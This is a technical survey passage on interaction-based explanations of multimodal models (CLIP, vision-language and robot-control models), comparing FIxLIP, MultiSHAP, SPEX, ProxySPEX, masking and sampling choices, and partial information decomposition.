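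If the references are perfect, the score is zero whenever the image or the caption is missing. Neither single words nor pairs of words then have any effect without the image, but two words can still interact when the image is present. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 only when the words "black" and "dog" and the patch showing the dog are all present. If the text encoder multiplies the two words' signals, the straight-line method gives 0.5 to "black" with the patch and 0.5 to "dog" with the patch. FIxLIP at $p=0.5$ gives 0.5 to all three pairs, including "black" with "dog", −0.25 to each single feature, and 0.125 to the starting level.

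| What remains | True score | Word-patch table | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words and the patch | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| One word and the patch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both words, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The word-patch table is exact for the full input but badly wrong when one word is missing. FIxLIP is off by 0.125 for every input. Terms within the caption can therefore make an explanation more faithful even when the caption has no effect by itself. As with the sarcasm detector, the 0.5 for "black" with "dog" is a share of a three-way effect.

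If the reference terms are small, the table is enough to show which region matched each word in this caption. Predicting how the score would change if words or patches were removed also requires the other terms.

Neither method directly tests whether CLIP represents which words belong together, because masking removes words without swapping them. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* considers captions that contain the same words but attach the colours to different objects, such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". A developer can test whether CLIP distinguishes two such captions by scoring both.

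### Dolls, dollars and arrows

Interactions can reveal a match that a heatmap would not show. Baniecki and colleagues give an example in which the caption mentions a doll suspended between two parking meters. The strongest interaction is between "doll" and a patch of the photograph where the word "dollar" is visible, and they remark that the model may be "right for the wrong reasons". An ordinary heatmap might highlight the same patch, but a reader could easily assume the patch mattered because of the parking meters.

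This interaction is a good reason to suspect that CLIP matched the spelling, but it isn't proof, since the patch contains more than those letters. Editing the photograph would be a better test. If replacing "dollar" with "coin" makes the score fall sharply, the printed word mattered. If the score hardly changes, the doll itself was probably enough for a good match.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a version of CLIP for medical images. Scans often contain arrows and labels that doctors have added. In a breast image with an arrow pointing to a nodule, the arrow mattered more for the word "nodule" than the nodule itself did. A high score for the right caption would then be poor evidence that the model could find a nodule in an unmarked scan. The paper's examples are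 a few selected images, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Longer captions and smaller patches

FIxLIP becomes less faithful as the number of tokens and patches grows. The number of pairs grows even faster, so the estimate for each pair is based on less evidence unless the number of scores also grows. FIxLIP's tests on SigLIP-2 fit this pattern, although the differences are small. With four objects, its pointing-game score was 0.89 for the model with 64 patches, 0.87 with 196 and 0.85 with 256. The 256-patch model is also a larger network, so the number of patches may not be the only cause.

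Medical captions make the problem worse because the text encoder breaks rare words into fragments. BiomedCLIP splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A mask can hide "dle" and leave "sad", which produces a caption that no doctor would write. Rymarski and colleagues use a grammar parser to group the fragments into phrases before running FIxLIP, so that each phrase is masked or kept whole.

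On 128 short captions, explanations with grouped words ranked masked inputs in almost the same order as BiomedCLIP did, with a median correlation close to 0.9. Their median adjusted $R^2$, which penalises additional terms, was above 0.7. Both values were higher than without grouping.

The evidence is less clear for captions of more than 30 words. Grouping reduced more than 70 features to fewer than 15 and gave a much higher adjusted $R^2$. But the ordinary $R^2$ was similar with and without grouping, so much of the advantage came from the penalty for extra terms in the adjusted $R^2$. The ungrouped explanations did slightly better on insertion and deletion.

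Grouping also removes detail that a doctor may need. For a head scan captioned "left parotiditis" (an inflamed salivary gland), the grouped explanation gives one number for each pairing of the whole phrase with an image patch. This looks cleaner than the version with word fragments, but it can't show whether the word "left" had any effect on BiomedCLIP's output.

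## Interactions in models that answer questions and act

CLIP encodes pictures and text separately, so FIxLIP can compute two million scores from about 3,000 encoder runs. A model that answers questions about a picture usually processes the picture and the words together, so every combination of a masked picture and a masked question needs its own run. Such a model may also produce a sentence or a series of movements instead of a single score, so anyone explaining it must first choose a number to explain.

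### Turning an answer into a number

If the model picks from a fixed list of answers, the number to explain can be the score of one answer. For the true-or-false trolley puzzle, Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". Free-text answers are harder to handle because masking the input usually changes their wording, so they keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability changes when parts of the input are masked.

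The size of a joint effect again depends on the choice of scale. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that seeing a dog raises the probability of the word "dog" from 0.1 to 0.9, seeing a ball does the same for "basketball", and neither affects the other's word. Ignoring the other words, the sentence has a probability of 0.01 with neither visible, 0.09 with one and 0.81 with both. The joint effect is 0.64, although the dog and the ball act on separate words. Log-probabilities add up across tokens, so on that scale the joint effect is zero.

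Kang and colleagues used log-probabilities to explain why LLaVA-NeXT, a model that writes text about images, described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into 48 cells and blurred different sets of them. Cells showing the dog interacted positively with cells showing the ball. Cells showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, as expected if a single part is enough to recognise the dog.

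They take the positive interaction as a sign that the model understands what the dog is doing with the ball. That may be right, but the ball could also be easier to identify next to the dog. Since the score is a sum over tokens, one could calculate the joint effect for each word. An effect concentrated on "playing" would support their reading better than one concentrated on "basketball". The question stayed intact, so the example shows interactions within the picture but not those between the picture and the text.

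### A number for every patch and word

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures interactions between the picture and the text. The method divides the picture into 49 patches, and hides patches by setting them to zero and words by replacing them with a mask token. For each patch and word, it averages their joint effect over random subsets of the other patches and words. The paper applies the method to CLIP and to two models that answer questions: ViLT, which processes patches and words together, and GestaltMML, which diagnoses rare genetic diseases from photographs of faces.

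How the coalitions are sampled determines which index the average estimates. It estimates the Banzhaf interaction index if every subset of the other features is equally likely, and the Shapley interaction index if every subset size is equally likely and so is every subset of a given size. Wang and Wang define their score with Shapley weights and say that they stratify by size, but their written algorithm draws subsets uniformly.

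The difference is large in practice because subsets drawn uniformly nearly always leave out about half of the picture and question, while sampling by size also includes nearly complete inputs.

The algorithm skips a pair if its patch or word is already in the coalition, so only a quarter of the coalitions are used for any one pair. With 128 coalitions, each pair's value is an average of about 32 joint effects. An eight-word question would take about 16,000 runs of the model, even if the program never repeated a run.

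Wang and Wang summarise an example with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. A ratio above 0.5 means that positive interactions outweigh negative ones.

| Question | Model's answer | Positive total | Negative total | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a face | Correct | 45.59 | 38.92 | 0.54 |
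| "Are both dogs white?" | Correct | 32.74 | 46.64 | 0.41 |
| "What color is the top of the bottle in the fridge?" | Wrong | 46.48 | 28.25 | 0.62 |

The wrong answer has the highest ratio, so the ratio does not show whether an answer is right. Wang and Wang accept this and argue that positive and negative interactions can each help or harm.

Wang and Wang's interpretations of the signs of particular interactions are less convincing. In one example, the model correctly answers "no" to a question about a photograph of a white dog and a brown dog. The word "white" interacts negatively with the white dog, which they interpret as the model filtering out misleading evidence. But the score being explained is the one for "no", so a simpler interpretation is that a white dog counts against "no" when the question is about white dogs, and that the brown dog outweighed it.

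For the bottle, they blame positive interactions with colourful objects for the wrong answer, "orange". This makes sense if they explained the score for "orange". They say they explain the predicted answer, but their definition uses the correct one. If they explained the score for "white", the correct answer, the same interactions supported it.

Across 500 examples from each dataset, the average ratio was 0.52 for both everyday questions and diagnoses, although accuracy was 75% for the questions and 63% for the diagnoses. Averages this close to 0.5 would need to be compared with sampling noise. The ratio varied more between diseases, from 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, which has less distinctive facial features, to 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very distinctive ones. Noonan syndrome was in between in both ratio and distinctiveness, but three diseases are too few to establish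 a pattern.

Like the word-patch tables for CLIP, MultiSHAP's numbers can't be used to predict the model's output for a masked input. Wang and Wang support these numbers with heatmaps and ratios instead of a faithfulness score.

### Searching without listing every group

A picture with 49 patches and a question with eight words form 392 patch-word pairs. A film review of 256 words has 32,640 pairs of words and 2.8 million groups of three. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few of these combinations have large effects, so it doesn't have to score them all.

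It searches the Fourier expansion. For the combining classifier, with $s_t$ and $s_v$ equal to 1 for present and −1 for absent, this is

$$f=0.3+0.2\,s_t+0.2\,s_v+0.2\,s_ts_v$$

Multiplying the coefficient of a group of $k$ features by $2^k$ gives its Banzhaf interaction, which is $4\times0.2=0.8$ for the text and image. SPEX searches for the large coefficients in three steps:

1. **Tie features together.** With three features, for example, keep the third only when the other two are both present or both absent, so that $s_3=s_1s_2$. This takes four masks instead of eight, but only the sum of two coefficients is now visible: the one for feature 3 and the one for the pair of features 1 and 2.
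2. **Flip features.** Run the four masks again with feature 3 switched from present to absent and vice versa. This reverses the sign of feature 3's coefficient but not the pair's. If the sum was 0.4 and becomes −0.4, it came from feature 3. If it stays at 0.4, it came from the pair.
3. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove each coefficient found from every other sum that includes it. This can expose another large coefficient, so the search continues until it finds no more.

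In their experiments, Kang and colleagues used three sets of 256 tied masks. Each set collapses all $2^n$ coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. Flipping features one at a time would take too long, so SPEX flips groups of them chosen with an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages from noisy transmissions. The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of $n$. SPEX uses 27,648 runs for 37 to 92 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992.

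The table gives the average $R^2$ on new random masks of film reviews. The additive column contains the better of LIME and Banzhaf values.

| Words in the review | SPEX | Additive explanation | Terms SPEX used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 150 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |

For reviews of 32 to 63 words, an explanation that included every pair already reached 0.90, so larger groups added little. SPEX's advantage over additive explanations was also smaller on some other tasks. When a language model answered questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached 0.48 and Banzhaf values reached 0.44.

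### Decision trees as a stand-in

ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, reaches the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It trains a series of decision trees on the masked inputs, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees into a Fourier expansion and keeps the largest coefficients. A final regression adjusts those coefficients to the model's scores if doing so improves the predictions.

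The conversion is exact. Where a tree splits on a feature, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. For example, a tree can copy the combining classifier by checking for the text first. Without the text, it returns 0.1. With the text, it checks for the image and returns 0.9 if the image is present and 0.1 if not, which is $0.5+0.4s_v$. The average of the branches is $0.3+0.2s_v$, and half their difference is $0.2+0.2s_v$. Multiplying the half-difference by $s_t$ and adding the average gives the classifier's expansion above.

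The largest budget that Butler and colleagues tested comes to about 3,550 runs for an image and caption with 72 features. On CLIP, ProxySPEX was about five times faster overall than SPEX.

Trees choose one split at a time, so they find an interaction more easily when some of its features also matter alone or in smaller groups. No single split helps with XOR, for example. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did worse on an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features, with no smaller terms.

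### Do only a few interactions matter?

Kang and colleagues note that SPEX's explanations use a tiny fraction of all possible terms, but this is weak evidence that few interactions matter. A 256-word review has $2^{256}$ possible terms, so any list short enough to store would contain only a tiny fraction of them. In reviews of 8 to 15 words, where SPEX was almost exact, its explanations used 37% of the possible terms.

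Faithfulness on new masks is a better test, because it measures how much of the model's behaviour the short list reproduces. The results are good for short reviews and mixed for long ones. An $R^2$ of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, which could come from thousands of small interactions or from a few large ones that the search missed. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

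The evidence that large interactions come with smaller ones has a similar gap. Butler and colleagues looked for this structure in SPEX explanations that had an $R^2$ above 0.9, so they could not see interactions that SPEX missed.

Neither paper measures faithfulness on a model that writes text about images. Butler and colleagues tested 50 images and captions, but they used CLIP and explained its contrastive loss, which depends on how well a caption matches its own image compared with others. The two papers' only example from a model like LLaVA-NeXT is the photograph of the dog. Anyone explaining such a model can still check the assumption for a single answer by running the model on new masks and comparing its scores with the explanation's predictions.

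*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that write text, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its method, TRACE, searches for a fixed number of image regions that together best support an answer. Adding the best region at each step can miss regions that are useful only in combination, so TRACE samples whole sets, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round.

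On RePOPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, a single mask found by TRACE corrected 94.4% of the cases for Qwen and 96.0% for LLaVA. These masks clearly affect the answers, but they don't measure interactions, so the regions in a set might work only together or might each contribute separately.

### Building interactions into the model

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* uses an extended version of I²MoE, which has one component, or expert, for synergy (evidence that works in combination), one for redundancy (evidence available from either modality) and one for each modality alone. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the experts' predictions. For each pair of important features, the paper estimates the Shapley interaction index from only four random coalitions. It calculates these estimates from the synergy expert's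 output, so they don't directly describe the whole model's prediction.

To test the scores, the paper hides the top 5% of pairs and compares the damage with that caused by hiding random pairs from the same pool of important features.

| Task | Nothing hidden | Random pairs hidden | Synergy pairs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, from poster and plot (F1) | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| Type of app screen (accuracy) | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
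| Hate speech in tweets with images (accuracy) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The paper reports larger drops for the selected pairs on all three tasks, but the drops were not larger for hate speech. Each result also comes from one trained copy of the model. Hiding both features of a pair removes their separate effects as well as their interaction, so even a large drop would not prove that the features interact.

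The redundancy score has a more basic problem. It is meant to be high when either feature alone is almost enough, but its formula uses only the stronger feature's effect and the effect of both together. Suppose an image patch raises the model's score by 0.8, a word has no effect, and the two together raise it by 0.8. The pair gets a redundancy score of 0.8, the same as two features that each raise the model's score by 0.8 alone and raise it by no more together.

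### Video, question and answer options

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) used Shapley values to study six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each frame and each word is a feature, and the output being explained is the model's score for the letter of the correct answer. They took 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets and sampled 5,000 coalitions per explanation.

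A modality's contribution can be measured by its share of the absolute Shapley values. For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos, the shares were 30% for the video, 14% for the question and 56% for the answer options. The video's share was divided among up to 180 frames, and the average frame contributed much less than the average word.

Hiding whole modalities gave similar results. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 70% to 44% without the video, to 64% without the question and to 22% without the answer options. LLaVA-Video did slightly better without the question, but only by two questions out of 50. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models often choose the option that best matches the video, regardless of the question.

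Matching an option to a video is an interaction, because without the options a video gives no reason to choose the letter B over the letter C. Additive Shapley values can't show this interaction, but the accuracies give a rough estimate of its size. If VideoLLaMA3 would be right 20% of the time given only the question, as it would be by guessing among five options, the joint effect of video and options is 70 − 44 − 22 + 20 = 24 percentage points.

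Pollard and Wray also found that adding wrong options made the video features more important. With ten more options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26. But on LVBench, whose videos are about an hour long, the drop shrank from 20 points to 15, so adding wrong options doesn't always make a model more dependent on the video.

### Success at a task

A robot's early movements change what its cameras record later, so masking an input once can affect everything that follows. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore explains the robot's success or failure at its task. It studies OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks. This model controls a robot arm using images from two cameras, the positions of the robot's parts, and a written instruction.

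They divide one successful attempt at each task into three to six phases, based on changes in the robot's movements. A feature is one modality during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase. To remove a feature, they replace it with an average image, average positions or an empty instruction, then rerun the whole attempt from the same starting point. Computing Shapley values for 20 features takes 2,688 simulated attempts per task.

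The most important modality changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. Replacing the features with the highest Shapley values reduced success more than replacing those that most changed the robot's immediate action (scores of 0.81 and 0.67, where higher is better). An input's effect on the next movement therefore only imperfectly predicts its effect on the task.

For pairs of features from different phases, Kim and Park average the joint effect over 32 coalitions, with small and large coalitions evenly represented. Their measure resembles the Shapley interaction index, but they state that it does not approximate the index.

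They then measured the strongest interactions again on 32 new coalitions, to avoid relying on pairs that were extreme only by chance. The average joint effect was 0.182 for 52 positive pairs, −0.066 for 38 negative pairs and 0.006 for 60 pairs chosen because their first estimates were near zero. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the positive pairs added an average of about 18 percentage points to the chance of success beyond their separate effects. This is better evidence of interaction than a heatmap, though it comes from one model in simulation.

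Kim and Park also report that, among pairs with negative interactions, the later input contributed 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one was missing. Some increase is expected, because a negative interaction means that each input contributes more when the other is missing.

More surprisingly, a robot can compensate for a lost input without returning to its original path. Among the negative pairs where losing the earlier input had pushed the arm off course, the later input restored success without restoring the path in 62.5% of cases, averaged over tasks. An explanation would have to cover both the arm's path and its success to capture the detour and the compensation.

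## Removed inputs, unseen combinations and synergy in the data

Removing part of an input usually means giving the model something unlike its training data, such as a meme with a grey square instead of a photograph. Two simple models show why this matters. Suppose each example in a dataset has a text bit $t$, an image bit $v$ and a label, which are all 1 in half the examples and all 0 in the other half. Model A outputs the average of the two bits, $(t+v)/2$, and model B outputs their product, $tv$.

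Both models get every example right. A is additive, so it has no interaction, while B has one. They differ only on mismatched pairs, which do not occur in the data. For these pairs, A outputs 0.5 and B outputs 0.

### Does B's interaction belong in an explanation?

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what would happen if something changed. In the real example where both bits are 1, changing the image bit to 0 would lower A's output to 0.5 and B's to 0. The outputs would differ because of B's interaction. A pair missing from a dataset can still occur, since anyone can put a new caption on an old photograph. A moderator with a threshold of 0.4 would see no difference between A and B until users started mixing captions and pictures.

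On the other hand, nothing in the data favours B over A. For bits, $tv=(t+v)/2-(t-v)^2/2$, and the last term is zero for every real example because $t=v$. B's interaction has therefore never affected a real prediction, and a network could learn it or not depending on its random seed. Sometimes the mismatched pairs are also practically impossible. For example, a patient's tissue image always comes with that patient's own genes.

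There is therefore a strong case for including the interaction in an explanation when people can change one modality without the other, as they can with memes. When they can't, the interaction describes model behaviour that may never matter. Either way, the explanation should include a note that the interaction was estimated from pairs absent from the model's training data.

### What replaces the missing part

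Researchers fill in a removed input with a fixed reference, such as a blank patch or a mask token, or with sampled values. Marginal sampling takes values from other examples, whatever the rest of the input contains, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional sampling also averages the outputs, but uses only values that could occur with the remaining features. To replace the photograph in a meme about skunks, a researcher would use photographs of all kinds under marginal sampling, but only photographs that go with the caption under conditional sampling.

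These choices give the following joint effects for the example with both bits at 1:

| What replaces a removed bit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Values from other examples, drawn separately for each bit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Values from other examples, with both bits from the same one | 0 | 0.5 |
| Values that fit the remaining bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows differ only when both bits are missing. In that case, B's average output is 0.25 if the replacements come from separate examples and 0.5 if they come from the same real example.

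In the last row, a text bit of 1 leaves only one possible image bit, so both models output 1 with the image removed. They also output 1 with the text removed, and 0.5 on average with both removed. The joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Conditional sampling therefore reverses the sign of B's interaction and produces an interaction for A, which is additive. With a fixed reference, an additive model's interaction is always zero.

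This is not peculiar to bits. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, study the additive model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with normally distributed features. Its interaction is zero under fixed values and marginal sampling, but under conditional sampling it is

$$-\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}\,\beta_2(x_1-\mu_1)-\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}\,\beta_1(x_2-\mu_2)$$

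where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the features' means, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{12}$ their covariance. The formula gives zero if the features are uncorrelated. The −0.5 for model A correctly describes the data, in which either bit makes the other unnecessary. But it is misleading about A's arithmetic, because A always needs both bits to reach 1.

### Marginal or conditional sampling

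Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same data, two bits that are always equal, to argue for marginal sampling. Their model outputs the first bit and ignores the second. When both bits are 1, conditional sampling gives the ignored bit a Shapley value of 1/4, and marginal sampling gives it zero. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so they argue that the others should keep their usual distribution. Some researchers therefore call marginal sampling "interventional", although the intervention changes the numbers entering the program, not the people or objects those numbers describe.

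Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue against marginal sampling because it combines parts of different examples into inputs on which the model may behave erratically. To test this, they generated points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite bit instead. Their detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. With marginal sampling, a quarter of explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations that used conditional sampling failed far less often.

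The splices caused these errors because they broke the same correlations that an outlier breaks. This is close to the worst case for marginal sampling, since the detector is designed to react to unusual combinations. A model that detects photographs with false captions would have the same problem.

In their second experiment, on hidden discrimination, they trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. Conditional sampling gave similar explanations for the two networks. The zero may accurately describe the copy's use of the "sex" column and still mislead an auditor, because the copy can recover much of the same information from other columns.

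Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, make the difference between the methods precise. Suppose two models differ by at most $d$ on realistic inputs, and their outputs are never larger than $M$ in absolute value. If the filled-in input is realistic with probability $Q$, their scores for the same masked input differ by at most

$$d\,Q+2M(1-Q)$$

For models A and B, $d$ is 0 and $M$ is 1. With the text bit fixed at 1, replacing the image bit with zero always gives an unrealistic pair, so $Q$ is 0 and the bound is 2. Marginal sampling gives a realistic pair half of the time, so the bound is 1. Conditional sampling always gives a realistic pair, so the bound is 0 and the two models must get the same explanation. The actual differences between the models' explanations are 0.5 with zero replacement, 0.25 with marginal sampling and 0 with conditional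 sampling.

The dispute centers on whether models that agree on all realistic inputs should get the same explanation, a requirement Lin and colleagues call strong implementation invariance. The weak version covers only models that agree on every input, realistic or not, and all three removal methods satisfy it.

Conditional sampling is also harder, since it requires a good model of which photographs go with which captions. Errors in that model carry over into the explanation of the model being studied.

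Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional methods depends on the purpose, and they tested both on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each borrower could set up to ten features to the average, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. Marginal rankings lowered the predicted odds of default much more, because conditional rankings included features that the model did not use, and changing those had no effect. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Conditional rankings identified more of the 40, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group.

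If the aim is to explain the model, marginal sampling and fixed values have a further advantage for interactions. Conditional sampling gives A and B the same value, −0.5, so it can't distinguish an additive model from one that multiplies its inputs. Marginal sampling and fixed values can still create unrealistic inputs, but a developer can look at the spliced pairs behind a joint effect and judge whether any of them could plausibly occur.

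### Black, blurred and masked pictures

A replacement that looks empty to a person can still be evidence to a model. Suppose a model is given a photograph taken at night and the question "Is it night?", and it gives "yes" a score of 0.9. Without the question, "yes" scores 0.5 for any picture. If a black picture replaces the photograph, "yes" scores 1.0 with the question, because black looks like night. The joint effect is then 0.9 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.1. If the replacements are instead photographs from other examples, half of them taken at night, the average score with the question might be 0.5, which makes the joint effect 0.4.

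*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that replacing pixels can bias ResNets, an older type of image network. Transformers process an image as a set of patches, so a program can instead make the model ignore some patches. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) does this by masking the attention between patches.

In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of removing inputs from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used Shapley values to calculate a bias score for each of 100 answers. The score is high when the question pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the picture, and low when the picture pulls it away. They also removed each picture completely and measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from its probabilities when given only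 text. A distance of zero would mean perfect removal.

| Replacement for the picture | Distance from the text-only answer | Average bias score of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (attention masking) | 0.37 | +0.181 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | +0.034 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.154 |
| Black | 2.72 | −0.148 |
| Grey | 3.27 | −0.030 |
| Blurred copy | 3.14 | +0.138 |

The average score for wrong answers is positive with three of the methods and negative with three others, so zero has no fixed meaning on this scale. The ranking of the examples varies much less between methods, and each method's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.947 with the ranking from attention masking.

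The exact averages may be unreliable, because the share of wrong answers should be the same for every method, but the published averages for correct, wrong and all answers imply shares from 6% to 19%. Although the experiment measured single attributions, not interactions, a joint effect depends on the same kind of masked scores, so its sign could change in the same way.

The best replacement also depends on the test. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) got a better balance of results with blurred images than with blank images or noise. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced image signals inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B instead of changing the picture. In the early layers, average signals preserved performance most consistently, while zeros and noise did more immediate harm. Zeros may therefore do part of their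 damage because they are unlike the signals the model normally processes, not because information about the picture is lost.

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Steerling-8B to fill in words hidden behind a mask token. The share of hidden words varied from none to all, so masked text is an ordinary input for this model.

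A multimodal model could learn in the same way, but this would not settle the dispute over sampling. A model trained on the matching bits, with one sometimes masked, would learn to output 1 whenever the visible bit was 1. The joint effect of the two bits would then be −0.5, as it is under conditional sampling.

### Synergy in the data

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes the data without reference to any model's calculation. It starts from mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. For two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a label $Y$, the decomposition splits the information that the modalities give together into four parts:

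$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=S+R+U_1+U_2$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to the first and second modality, and $S$ is synergy, which is available only from both together. The first modality alone therefore gives $R+U_1$, and the second gives $R+U_2$.

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition, usually of redundancy or of unique information. The equations alone determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

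$$S-R=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)$$

In the dataset of matching bits, each bit gives one bit of information about the label, and so does the pair. Subtracting the information from each bit from the pair's information gives −1. If no part can be negative, $R$ must be 1 and everything else 0. Model B has an interaction even though the data contain no synergy.

Conversely, data can contain synergy even when a model can get every label right by applying a threshold to an additive score. Suppose the label is the AND of two independent fair bits, which such a model can predict perfectly, as described earlier. Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the label and the pair gives 0.81, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. The data must therefore contain synergy under any definition in which redundancy can't be negative.

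Synergy measured in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on it has interactions, nor do interactions in a model prove that the task needed them. In an extreme case described earlier, a network had a large interaction share on random data.

### Why one example is harder than an average

For a single example, the information that $x$ gives about the label $y$ is

$$i(x;y)=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

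This value is negative for an example if $x$ makes the true label less likely, but its average over all examples is never negative. Suppose half of all memes are hateful, and one hateful meme has a friendly caption. The caption alone lowers the probability of "hateful" to 1/8, so it gives −2 bits. The photograph alone leaves the probability at 1/2 and gives 0 bits. Together they raise it to 1 and give 1 bit.

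This example's information splits into redundancy $r$, the caption's unique part $u_1$, the photograph's unique part $u_2$ and synergy $s$. If $r = 0$, then $u_1 = -2$, $u_2 = 0$ and $s = 3$. If $r = -2$, then $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 2$ and $s = 1$. Both solutions fit the equations. For averages, the parts cannot be negative, so redundancy must lie between zero and the smaller of the two modalities' information. These limits don't apply to a single example, whose parts can be negative.

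The difference between synergy and redundancy is 3 in both solutions. In general it is

$$s-r=\log_2 p(y\mid x_1,x_2)-\log_2 p(y\mid x_1)-\log_2 p(y\mid x_2)+\log_2 p(y)$$

This is a joint effect on the log-probability scale. Frye and colleagues show that conditional sampling from a perfect model gives $p(y\mid x_S)$ when only the features in $S$ remain. On this scale, a perfect model's conditional joint effect is therefore the example's synergy minus its redundancy. This is why the effect was negative for the matching bits and couldn't distinguish A from B.

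### An estimate for each example

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, choose a definition of $r$ and estimate it for real data with a method called LSMI. They first rewrite the information as a difference between two surprises, $i(x;y)=h(x)-h(x\mid y)$. The first, $h(x)=-\log p(x)$, is large if the input is rare, and the second is large if it is rare among examples with the same label. Redundancy takes the smaller surprise each time:

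$$r=\min\big(h(x_1),h(x_2)\big)-\min\big(h(x_1\mid y),h(x_2\mid y)\big)$$

The other parts follow from the equations. LSMI needs three trained classifiers, one for each modality and one for both together, and two networks that estimate how rare an input is. It took about eight minutes on Food-101, a set of food photographs with text, compared with over 16 hours for an earlier method that gives only averages.

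On artificial data with added noise, LSMI's averages were close to the known values. For OR, it estimated 0.215 nats of redundancy and 0.345 of synergy, compared with correct values of 0.215 and 0.347 under a standard definition. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) On Food-101, its estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.98 for redundancy and 0.95 for the text's unique information.

The match on OR is puzzling because the formula gives different values for clean bits, with redundancy at 0.39 nats, each bit's unique information at −0.17, and synergy at 0.52. The noise probably explains the difference, since it changes which input is more surprising. But noise that carries no information about the label should not change how much information the modalities share.

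The same weakness affects real features, whose surprise depends on their units. Multiplying each of a modality's 100 features by ten adds 230 nats to both of its surprises, far more than the few nats of information about the label. If one modality has the smaller surprise in both comparisons, the formula counts all of its information as redundant and none as unique. In Yang and colleagues' results for Kinetic-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, one modality averages 0.000 nats of unique information under all nine training methods they compare.

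For a Food-101 example with its image missing, LSMI gives a redundancy of −1.5 nats and assigns 6.1 nats to the text alone. Someone who knew only that the image was missing would expect a redundancy of zero.

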